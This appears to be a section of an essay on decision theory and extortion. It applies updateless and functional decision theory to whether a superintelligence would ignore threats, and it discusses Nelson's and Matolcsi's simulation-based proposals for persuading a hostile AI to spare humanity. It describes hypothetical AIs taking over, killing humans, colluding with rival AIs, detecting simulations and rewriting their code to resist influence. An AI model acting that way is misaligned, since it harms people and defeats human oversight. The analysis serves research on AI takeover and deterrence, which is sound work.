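| Case | Demand | Harm | Lifetime demands needed to justify refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stock-trading program | $100 million | $150 million | 2 |
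| Alice and Bob | $1,000 | $10,000 | 11 |
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 1,001 |

This is the general rule for refusing, applied to the threats that actually come instead of those the target expected beforehand. A target that meets only one extortioner in its life would therefore pay once the letter came, while an FDT agent would refuse if the extortioner's error rate were low enough. Gauthier also rules out what he calls apocalyptic threats, where carrying out the threat would do more harm than the whole policy could do good. By the same reasoning, an agent in Bomb should pay the $100. But responsive extortioners could exploit this by threatening more harm than a policy of refusal could prevent.

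### Parfit's coconut

Derek Parfit thought that even Gauthier's more modest claims went too far. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) replies to Gauthier's work from before the 1994 article. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb to enslave the other, who can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Rescuers have just landed, so handing it over would not lead to slavery. Parfit concludes that it was rational to become someone who ignores threats but would be irrational to ignore this one.

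He supports this with another case, based on an idea of Thomas Schelling's. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber sees that threats are now pointless. While drugged, the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. If every act that came from a useful disposition were rational, burning the manuscripts would be rational too.

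A UDT agent can answer the case of the manuscripts, because it can have a policy of ignoring the robber that doesn't also require burning anything. The case of the coconut is harder. A UDT agent would like to make an exception for careless threats on the day the rescuers arrive, but Parfit allows us to assume that any exception would have made the policy less useful, in which case the agent keeps the coconut and dies.

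### Refusal as a commitment

A recent proposal is to read UDT and FDT as theories of commitment instead of theories of rational action. Both sides agree that a target should bind itself to refuse if it can do so before the extortioner makes her prediction. The proposal extends this to a single general commitment, made now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. If a letter comes later, the agent refuses out of loyalty to its earlier self, and can still admit that paying would be rational. On this reading, UDT and FDT are attempts to work out exactly what that commitment covers.

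This makes refusal easier to understand, since people often keep resolutions after they stop wanting to. But it covers only agents that have made the commitment and can keep it. UDT also requires refusal from a target that had never thought about extortion before the letter came. The commenter on MacAskill's post who raised the problem of selfish copies imagines a person in Bomb pointing out that they never made a binding commitment. The commenter admits having no reply unless someone can show that such selfish values are mistaken.

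DiGiovanni asked Wei Dai the underlying question of why a later self should honor a policy that it now thinks will leave it worse off. Dai has said that he no longer fully endorses UDT.

The usual argument for taking subjunctive dependence into account doesn't settle DiGiovanni's question. In Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, Twinky and her clone each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. Twinky can stay silent because she expects her clone to decide as she does, and she doesn't have to ignore anything she knows. To refuse, a target who has received the extortioner's letter has to give weight to outcomes in which no letter came, although it knows that one did. An agent could therefore stay silent in Twinky's position and still pay the extortioner.

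If the target chooses its policy as if it hadn't read the letter, it also has to decide what else to disregard. Suppose Bob disregards even who he is, so that he could turn out to be either Alice or Bob. Paying $1,000 then only moves money between two people he might be, so a policy of yielding costs him nothing on average. A policy of refusing gains him nothing and risks a combined loss of $10,500, which is the $10,000 Alice would destroy plus the $500 she would spend to do it. From that standpoint he should yield. A UDT agent avoids this result because it keeps its goals fixed when it disregards its observations. But a target that asks why it should honor its earlier policy can also ask why it should disregard its observations and not its goals.

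## Would a superintelligence ignore threats meant to stop it harming humans?

A superintelligence that followed UDT or FDT would probably ignore threats that people made only to influence it, even if they were trying to save their own lives. It would not have the same reason to ignore an offer of something in return for sparing them. People disagree about whether anyone could offer enough, and about whether a superintelligence would follow either theory.

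A policy of refusing threats matters when people would harm an AI only to change its behavior. Many things that people might do to a dangerous AI are not threats of this kind. If an AI attacked people who could still switch it off, they would switch it off to protect themselves, whether or not the prospect had ever deterred it. This would be more like locking up a thief than like extortion, and an AI that refuses threats would still try to avoid it. The best-known proposal for influencing an AI only through such incentives concerns one that has already taken over. The people who would punish or reward it live in other possible worlds, where it did not take over.

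### Nelson's proposal

Rolf Nelson described the plan on the SL4 mailing list in 2007. He imagined two possible futures. In one, people build a friendly AI in 2040 and all goes well. In the other, they accidentally release a hostile AI that wants only to calculate some number, C, to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware. Nelson assumes that he can't make the friendly future more likely, but he can promise to do the following if it comes about:

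1. He will ask the friendly AI to create a copy of the hostile AI that people might have built instead, with the same goals, beliefs and observations.
2. He will run the copy until it is about to decide whether to destroy humanity.
3. If it tries to, he will switch it off, so that it never calculates C.
4. If it rewrites its code to become friendly and finds a harmless way to calculate C, he will let it finish.

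The hostile AI in the other future has read everything on the internet, including this promise. It can't be sure it isn't the copy, so it has some reason to spare humanity. Nelson also promised to ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best and to act as if he had made that one, in case he had picked the wrong terms.

*Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), an entry on Nelson's blog, compares the plan to a story by the philosopher Adam Elga. Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded in 2004 that Dr. Evil should surrender because he can't tell whether he is the duplicate, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion. Nelson suspects that Elga would not give in.

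Nelson thought his plan would probably fail but might be worth trying because so much was at stake. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or its programmers might have built in the assumption that its world is real. It might also have a goal of never letting anyone manipulate it with rewards or punishments, even when giving in would serve its other goals. Such a goal goes further than refusing threats, because it would also make the AI turn down rewards that it would benefit from.

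Since the plan works only if the AI knows about it, some writers address the AI directly. *Message to Any Future AI* uses Nelson's idea to argue that an AI reading the essay is probably in a simulation that tests whether it is benevolent to humans.

### Punishment and payment

Nelson's promise combines a penalty with a reward, and a policy of refusing threats affects them differently. Suppose a hostile AI takes over in 90% of possible worlds. In the other 10%, people build a friendly AI and may later simulate the hostile one. The hostile AI wants planets, and sparing humans means giving up one planet in each world where it takes over, or 0.9 planets on average across all the worlds. It can't tell whether it is in a simulation, so it has to follow the same policy in both cases.

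The simulators could give the AI 20 real planets for sparing the simulated humans, or they could threaten to punish it for killing them by doing something it would mind as much as losing 20 planets. The table shows the AI's average gain or loss, in planets, compared with a world where nobody simulates it.

| What the simulators do | If its policy is to spare humans | If its policy is to kill them | Better policy for the AI |
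|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for sparing humans | +1.1 | 0 | spare |
| Punish killing, but only if they predict that the threat will work | −0.9 | 0 | kill |
| Punish killing whatever they predict | −0.9 | −2 | spare |

Punishing a simulated AI doesn't benefit the simulators in their own world, where people are already safe. They would do it only to influence the AI in worlds where it took over. If they can see that its policy is to refuse, they have no reason to threaten it, just as the extortioner in Mechanical Blackmail has no reason to start her program. An LDT agent therefore kills the humans in the second row and loses nothing by doing so.

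The payment works because an AI that accepts it ends up with more than it gave up. Let w be the share of worlds in which humans succeed, R the payment and C the cost of sparing humans. The AI should accept if

w × R > (1 − w) × C.

In the example, any payment above nine planets is enough.

The simulators in the last row are unresponsive, perhaps because they are angry about what the AI did elsewhere. Refusing doesn't deter them, so the AI does better by sparing humans. If only a share u of the simulators are unresponsive, the AI loses 2u planets on average by refusing and 0.9 by yielding, so it should refuse if u is below 45%. But an AI that yields may also attract demands from other agents. If it received two more demands as large as the first, it would lose 2.7 planets by yielding to all three, so it should refuse even if all the simulators were unresponsive and refusing lost it 2 planets.

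A CDT agent would spare humans in all three cases at these odds. It takes the existence of the simulation as given, and if it is the copy, killing humans would cause it to be punished or to lose the reward. A threat from other worlds could therefore protect humans from an AI that follows CDT but fail against one that follows UDT or FDT.

By the baseline test, Nelson's original plan was mostly an offer. If nobody had simulated the hostile AI, nobody in the friendly future would have calculated C. An AI that cares only about C is therefore no worse off if the copy is switched off than if it had never been run, and it is better off if the copy finishes calculating C. Elga's story, however, contains a threat, because Dr. Evil would rather have no duplicate than one that his enemies torture.

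### Why LDT agents need not be kind

LDT agents can cooperate with one another in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and some people hope that they would treat humans well for similar reasons. Nate Soares argues against this in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. His example is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It cooperates with other agents when that gets it more paperclips, but if it can get more by turning humans into paperclips, it does that instead.

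Soares illustrates this with a variation on Newcomb's problem in which someone fills the million-dollar box without considering what the agent will do. An LDT agent takes both boxes in this version. In the ordinary problem, it takes one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, because the predictor's decision to fill the box then depends on the agent's choice enough to outweigh the $1,000 it gives up. Humans who build a paperclip maximizer without being able to tell whether it will repay them are like the person who fills the box regardless, because they have already given it what it wants.

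Suppose humans keep the AI locked up and think there is a 50% chance that it would give them half the universe if they let it out. They expect to get a quarter of the universe, decide that this beats the alternatives, and release it. Because they would release the AI whether or not it would keep the bargain, it gains nothing by being trustworthy and would give up half the universe by keeping its word. To trade with it, the humans would have to release it only if it would keep the bargain, and Soares thinks that anyone who could read an AI's mind well enough to know this could probably build a friendly AI instead.

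Even humans who could read a superintelligence's mind might face competition from an AI that doesn't exist yet. A commenter on the post imagines such humans demanding half the universe from a paperclip maximizer while a rival laboratory is about to build a staple maximizer. If the two AIs can predict each other, the paperclip maximizer can refuse the humans' terms and let the rival AI be built, on condition that it fills three quarters of the universe with paperclips and one quarter with staples. The humans then get nothing, and both AIs do better than they would under the humans' deal.

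Soares also considers simulations run by surviving humans. In his example, the AI cares only about its own sensory rewards, and the humans promise to create many copies of it and give low rewards to those that betray them. He calls this a threat. An AI that gives in to threats will receive them, and its copies will average a reward of 0.5. One that refuses will very probably exist as a single copy with a reward of 1. He adds that humans who justify the threat by saying it might work have already lost, because they have shown that they are making it to change the AI's behavior. To influence an LDT agent, they would have to carry out the threat knowing that it would achieve nothing.

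Soares first says that even if the humans really would carry out their threat, the AI might as well ignore them, since its policy doesn't affect whether they punish it. That argument fails if they punish it only for refusing, because complying then protects it, as in the last row of the table. His better answer is that other agents would damage their own minds and hide the evidence if that let them extort the AI. He accepts that an AI would yield to a reckless human if nobody else it could ever meet would copy the trick. He strongly suspects that it would meet such imitators, but he doesn't estimate how many there are or how much they would demand.

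A commenter on the post suggests that updatelessness might help humans in another way. Under a fully developed UDT, an agent might choose its policy as if it didn't yet know which agent it was, and so give weight to everyone's goals. A second commenter has a similar idea but warns that nothing would make an AI adopt such a theory before it took over the world.

### Matolcsi's offer

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, replied that Soares had answered only weak versions of the idea. In his own version, people who end up with a friendly superintelligence and a large part of the universe spend a little of it on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. When an AI takes over in one of the simulations, they check whether it

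- stops anyone from building other dangerous AIs but otherwise leaves humans alone,
- changes its own code so that it will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, and
- does this before it is clever or well-informed enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.

If the AI spares Earth, the people running the simulation reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a server to run on. An AI that thinks it is probably in a simulation will therefore accept losing one planet if it is in the real world in order to gain ten if it is in a simulation. If it later discovers that it is in the real world, it can take the rest of the universe, but its code will already prevent it from harming the people on Earth.

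Soares said that an AI would easily recognize the real world, partly because the real world contains far more computing power than any human simulation. Matolcsi answers that this may be true of simulations humans could run today, but not of simulations run by a civilization that spans galaxies. If necessary, such a civilization could let life evolve on real planets and watch from a distance, which an AI that has only just taken over would struggle to detect.

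Matolcsi says he is making an offer, not a threat, and for an AI that wants planets he is right. If it refuses, it has as many planets as it would have had if nobody had simulated it. He rejects threats to torture AIs, mainly on moral grounds, and wants every simulated AI to be glad it came into existence, whatever it does. Another reason he gives is that AIs might classify the deal as a threat.

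His terms for an AI that wants only to survive are harder to classify. A simulated AI is certain to survive if it hands power to a successor with human values. It has a 50% chance if it only spares humans, and at most a 25% chance if it does neither. Suppose there is one real AI, which can survive whatever it does, and nine simulated copies. The table shows the results if the simulators let a quarter of the uncooperative copies survive.

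| | No simulations | It does neither | It spares humans | It hands over power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of surviving copies | 1 | 3.25 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Expected share of copies that survive | 100% | 32.5% | 55% | 100% |

An AI that wants as many copies of itself as possible to survive gains from the simulations even if it refuses to cooperate, so for it the proposal is an offer. But the proposal is a threat to an AI that wants the largest possible share of its copies to survive, because that AI would be better off if nobody simulated it. In the discussion that followed, Soares similarly said that an AI that cares about the average experience of its copies would treat the proposal as a threat and ignore it.

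### Does the number of simulations matter?

Matolcsi wanted to run so many simulations that an AI would think it was probably in one. Several commenters, including Soares, objected that the number makes no difference to an AI that wants planets. In the example, humans have a 10% chance of success and offer 20 planets in total. With one simulation in each successful world, the AI has a 10% chance of being in it and would get 20 planets for cooperating. With ten, its chance of being in one rises to about 53%, but it would get only two planets in each. Cooperating benefits the AI in both cases, and an agent that chooses one policy for all its copies gains the same average of 1.1 planets.

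Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that maximizes expected utility, but he doubts that the first AI to take over will be that consistent. Humans often ignore a small chance of a large reward, and an AI might too. He would therefore give the AI ten planets in each of a million simulations rather than ten million planets in a single one, since he would give up about the same total either way.

Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, pointed out that the AI can run simulations too. Suppose humans succeed in one world in a thousand and run a million simulations there, an average of 1,000 per world. An AI that takes over in nearly all the other worlds could run about 100,000 simulations in each, all showing a young AI that takes over and suffers no consequences. The young AI would then think it had only about a 1% chance of being in a human simulation. Matolcsi replied that rewarding cooperative AIs takes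 far more resources than running simulations. The AI would have to offer more than humans do. Some humans would give up many planets to save one, but an AI that values all planets equally would not.

The exchange shifted the argument from deceiving the AI to trading with it. Matolcsi says in a footnote that people in lucky worlds would simply be trading to save people in unlucky ones, with no clever trick, despite the mention of bamboozling in his title. Bushnaq thinks their bargaining power is roughly proportional to their chance of winning. He couldn't say whether humanity would gain an hour or a billion years from it.

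### Can the survivors afford it?

A commenter on Soares's post argues that humans don't need much, and that an AI might spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on the people alive when it takes over. The commenter complains that Soares devotes much of the post to whether an AI would spend half the universe on humans, although his opponents mainly claim that it would spend a tiny fraction.

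Soares's main reply is that the survivors may be too rare to offer enough even for that. He pictures the possible worlds as branches of a quantum multiverse, which keeps splitting as chance events turn out differently. We might be 50% confident that humanity will succeed because either nearly all branches succeed or nearly all fail and we don't know which, not because half of them succeed. If success in a failing branch would have needed 75 more coin tosses to come up heads, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² succeeds. The survivors would then have to hand over about 4 × 10²² stars for each star they wanted an AI to give up, which Soares estimates is everything they would own.

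Matolcsi finds such odds hard to believe, because small accidents can change history in a few years. A war might stop computer chip production, or an important researcher might fall ill. Soares agrees that the chances look much better if one goes back 50 years, since tiny disturbances can then change which people are born. But he thinks that the further back the survivors' history separates from ours, the less reason they have to care about us in particular, and the more doomed populations they could save instead.

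The lucky branches might influence an updateless AI even if they don't exist. If it chose its policy before working out how hard it is to build a friendly AI, it would still give weight to worlds in which the task is easy and people reward it generously. If those worlds had a 50% chance of being real when it chose, it would keep using that figure even if it later proved that there are hardly any. The same reasoning supports refusing blackmail after the letter has arrived, and someone who rejects that reasoning will reject this argument too. The argument also depends on which facts the AI sets aside when it chooses its policy, and no theory yet specifies them.

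The survivors also may not know what to offer. Hostile AIs could want paperclips, staples or giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi answers that the survivors can sample from the goals that hostile AIs are likely to have. If one in a thousand of these AIs wants paperclips, the survivors give paperclips one time in a thousand, so each AI receives what it is owed on average. Soares doubts that they could sample so accurately. If they spread their offers over a thousand times as many kinds of AI as really arise, each real AI can expect only a thousandth of what it is owed.

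The AI may also lose more than a planet by sparing humans. It might otherwise strip Earth to build its first spacecraft, and leaving people alive could delay it while other galaxies moved permanently out of reach. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If the AI is also racing expanding alien civilizations, Matolcsi puts the loss at up to one part in a hundred million. He thinks enough people would contribute for the survivors to give up one part in ten million. By the formula above, that would be just enough if humans succeeded in 10% of worlds. If they succeeded in 1%, they would need to give up about one part in a million.

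Even if the survivors can give the AI planets, they may not want to. Matolcsi worries that once he and his friends are safe, he will no longer see why he should give up planets for people in other worlds, so he wants to commit himself now. Wei Dai replied that nothing anyone does today could bind people after such a change, and compared it to a child promising to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Another commenter answered that an AI might still cooperate if it was only 50% sure of receiving the planets. In the example with 20 planets, this would reduce the average number it receives from 2 to 1, still slightly more than the 0.9 it gives up by sparing humans.

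The survivors are in the same position as a refuser who has received the letter. Paying doesn't help them, but a policy of paying might have saved them if things had gone differently. Survivors who followed UDT would therefore have a reason to pay that CDT survivors lack, if they valued the lives in the unlucky worlds enough. Someone who wants to fill the universe with as many happy lives as possible might value ten planets more than one saved Earth.

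Even if the deal works, an AI in a hurry to take over might kill billions of people first and accept a smaller reward. Soares thinks aliens who buy stored records of human minds from the AI are at least as likely to rescue us as human survivors in other branches. None of the estimates in this dispute rests on data, and the deal's prospects range from comfortable to hopeless depending on how rare the survivors are. The distinction between threats and payments shows only that an AI that refuses threats could still accept the deal.

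### Would a superintelligence refuse threats at all?

Soares's argument assumes that a superintelligence would follow LDT. People usually expect this because an agent that can rewrite its own code will correct a decision theory that loses money. But Retro Blackmail shows that a CDT agent that rewrites itself sees no benefit in refusing people whose predictions don't causally depend on the change.

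Nelson's simulators are people of this kind. They live in another world, and the real AI can't affect them by changing its code. A CDT agent that rewrote itself might therefore refuse every extortioner it met afterwards and still give in to the simulators. If it gave in because of Nelson's promise, humans would be safer than if it had started out with FDT.

One objection to Nelson's plan is that the AI could make itself unable to understand such threats before it looked at the outside world. Responsive simulators would see this when they ran the copy and give up, but unresponsive ones would punish it anyway. Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of achieving its goal in the real world if it destroys humanity and a 90% chance if it doesn't, and that simulators give it no chance if it ignores them. The precaution is then worthwhile only if the AI's chance of being in the real world is above 0.90/0.99,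 or about 91%. The AI would also have to think of the precaution before it knew about the danger.

Matolcsi thinks the critics are too sure that the first AI to take over will be an updateless maximizer of expected utility. He thinks it could easily follow something like CDT, which he considers very common among humans. A commenter disagreed that CDT is so common among humans, pointing to how they naturally respond to threats. People often defy threats even when doing so harms them, but this could come from anger or pride as easily as from a policy about predictors.

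DiGiovanni doubts that selection favors LDT. The answer seems to depend on which extortioners an AI meets during training. In the earlier game, a threatened AI loses 5 if it yields and 100 if it refuses. If developers train an AI on threats that arrive whatever it does, yielding scores better, so training will reinforce it. If the extortioners instead learn which AIs give in, and threaten every yielder but only 1% of refusers, a yielder still loses 5 but a refuser loses an average of 1, so training favors refusal. Even then, the AI may learn a habit that fits its training rather than a general theory that it would extend to distant simulators.

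An intelligent agent might also understand UDT and reject it. DiGiovanni told Dai that he cares only about the real world and sees no independent reason to act as if he cared about worlds that turned out not to exist. Dai found it puzzling that an earlier self, who knows less, should want to overrule a later self who knows more. DiGiovanni replied that the two have different incentives, because only the earlier self can still benefit from what others predict. If a superintelligence shared his view, it would commit to refusing future threats when it could, and give in when it had failed to commit in time.

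Developers could settle the question by building UDT into an AI from the start. Dai doubts UDT as a theory for himself, and he opposes building it into an AI even more strongly. An agent that follows UDT may never see a reason to stop, even if adopting it was a mistake.

Existing AI models provide little evidence on this question. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, some with agreed answers and some that divide decision theorists. Models that did better on the questions with agreed answers also tended to favor EDT on the disputed ones. EDT agents pay once the blackmail letter has arrived, so this result is not evidence that more capable models would refuse extortion. Developers have since released much stronger models, and a model may act differently under a real threat than its written answers suggest.

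### Threats against an AI that cares about humans

A friendly superintelligence could face the reverse problem, because anyone who wanted something from it could threaten the people it cares about. Suppose 100 extortioners each say they will kill 1,000 people unless the AI gives up resources that would have saved ten. If the AI gives in to all of them, 1,000 people die. If it refuses and 99 of them are responsive, the remaining one kills 1,000 people, which is equally bad. If two are unresponsive, refusing leads to 2,000 deaths. A paperclip maximizer would not face these threats, since it doesn't mind if people die. An AI that valued human life more highly would lose more by refusing, and people would die because of a policy they might never have accepted. A surrogate goal could protect people by giving extortioners something else to threaten.
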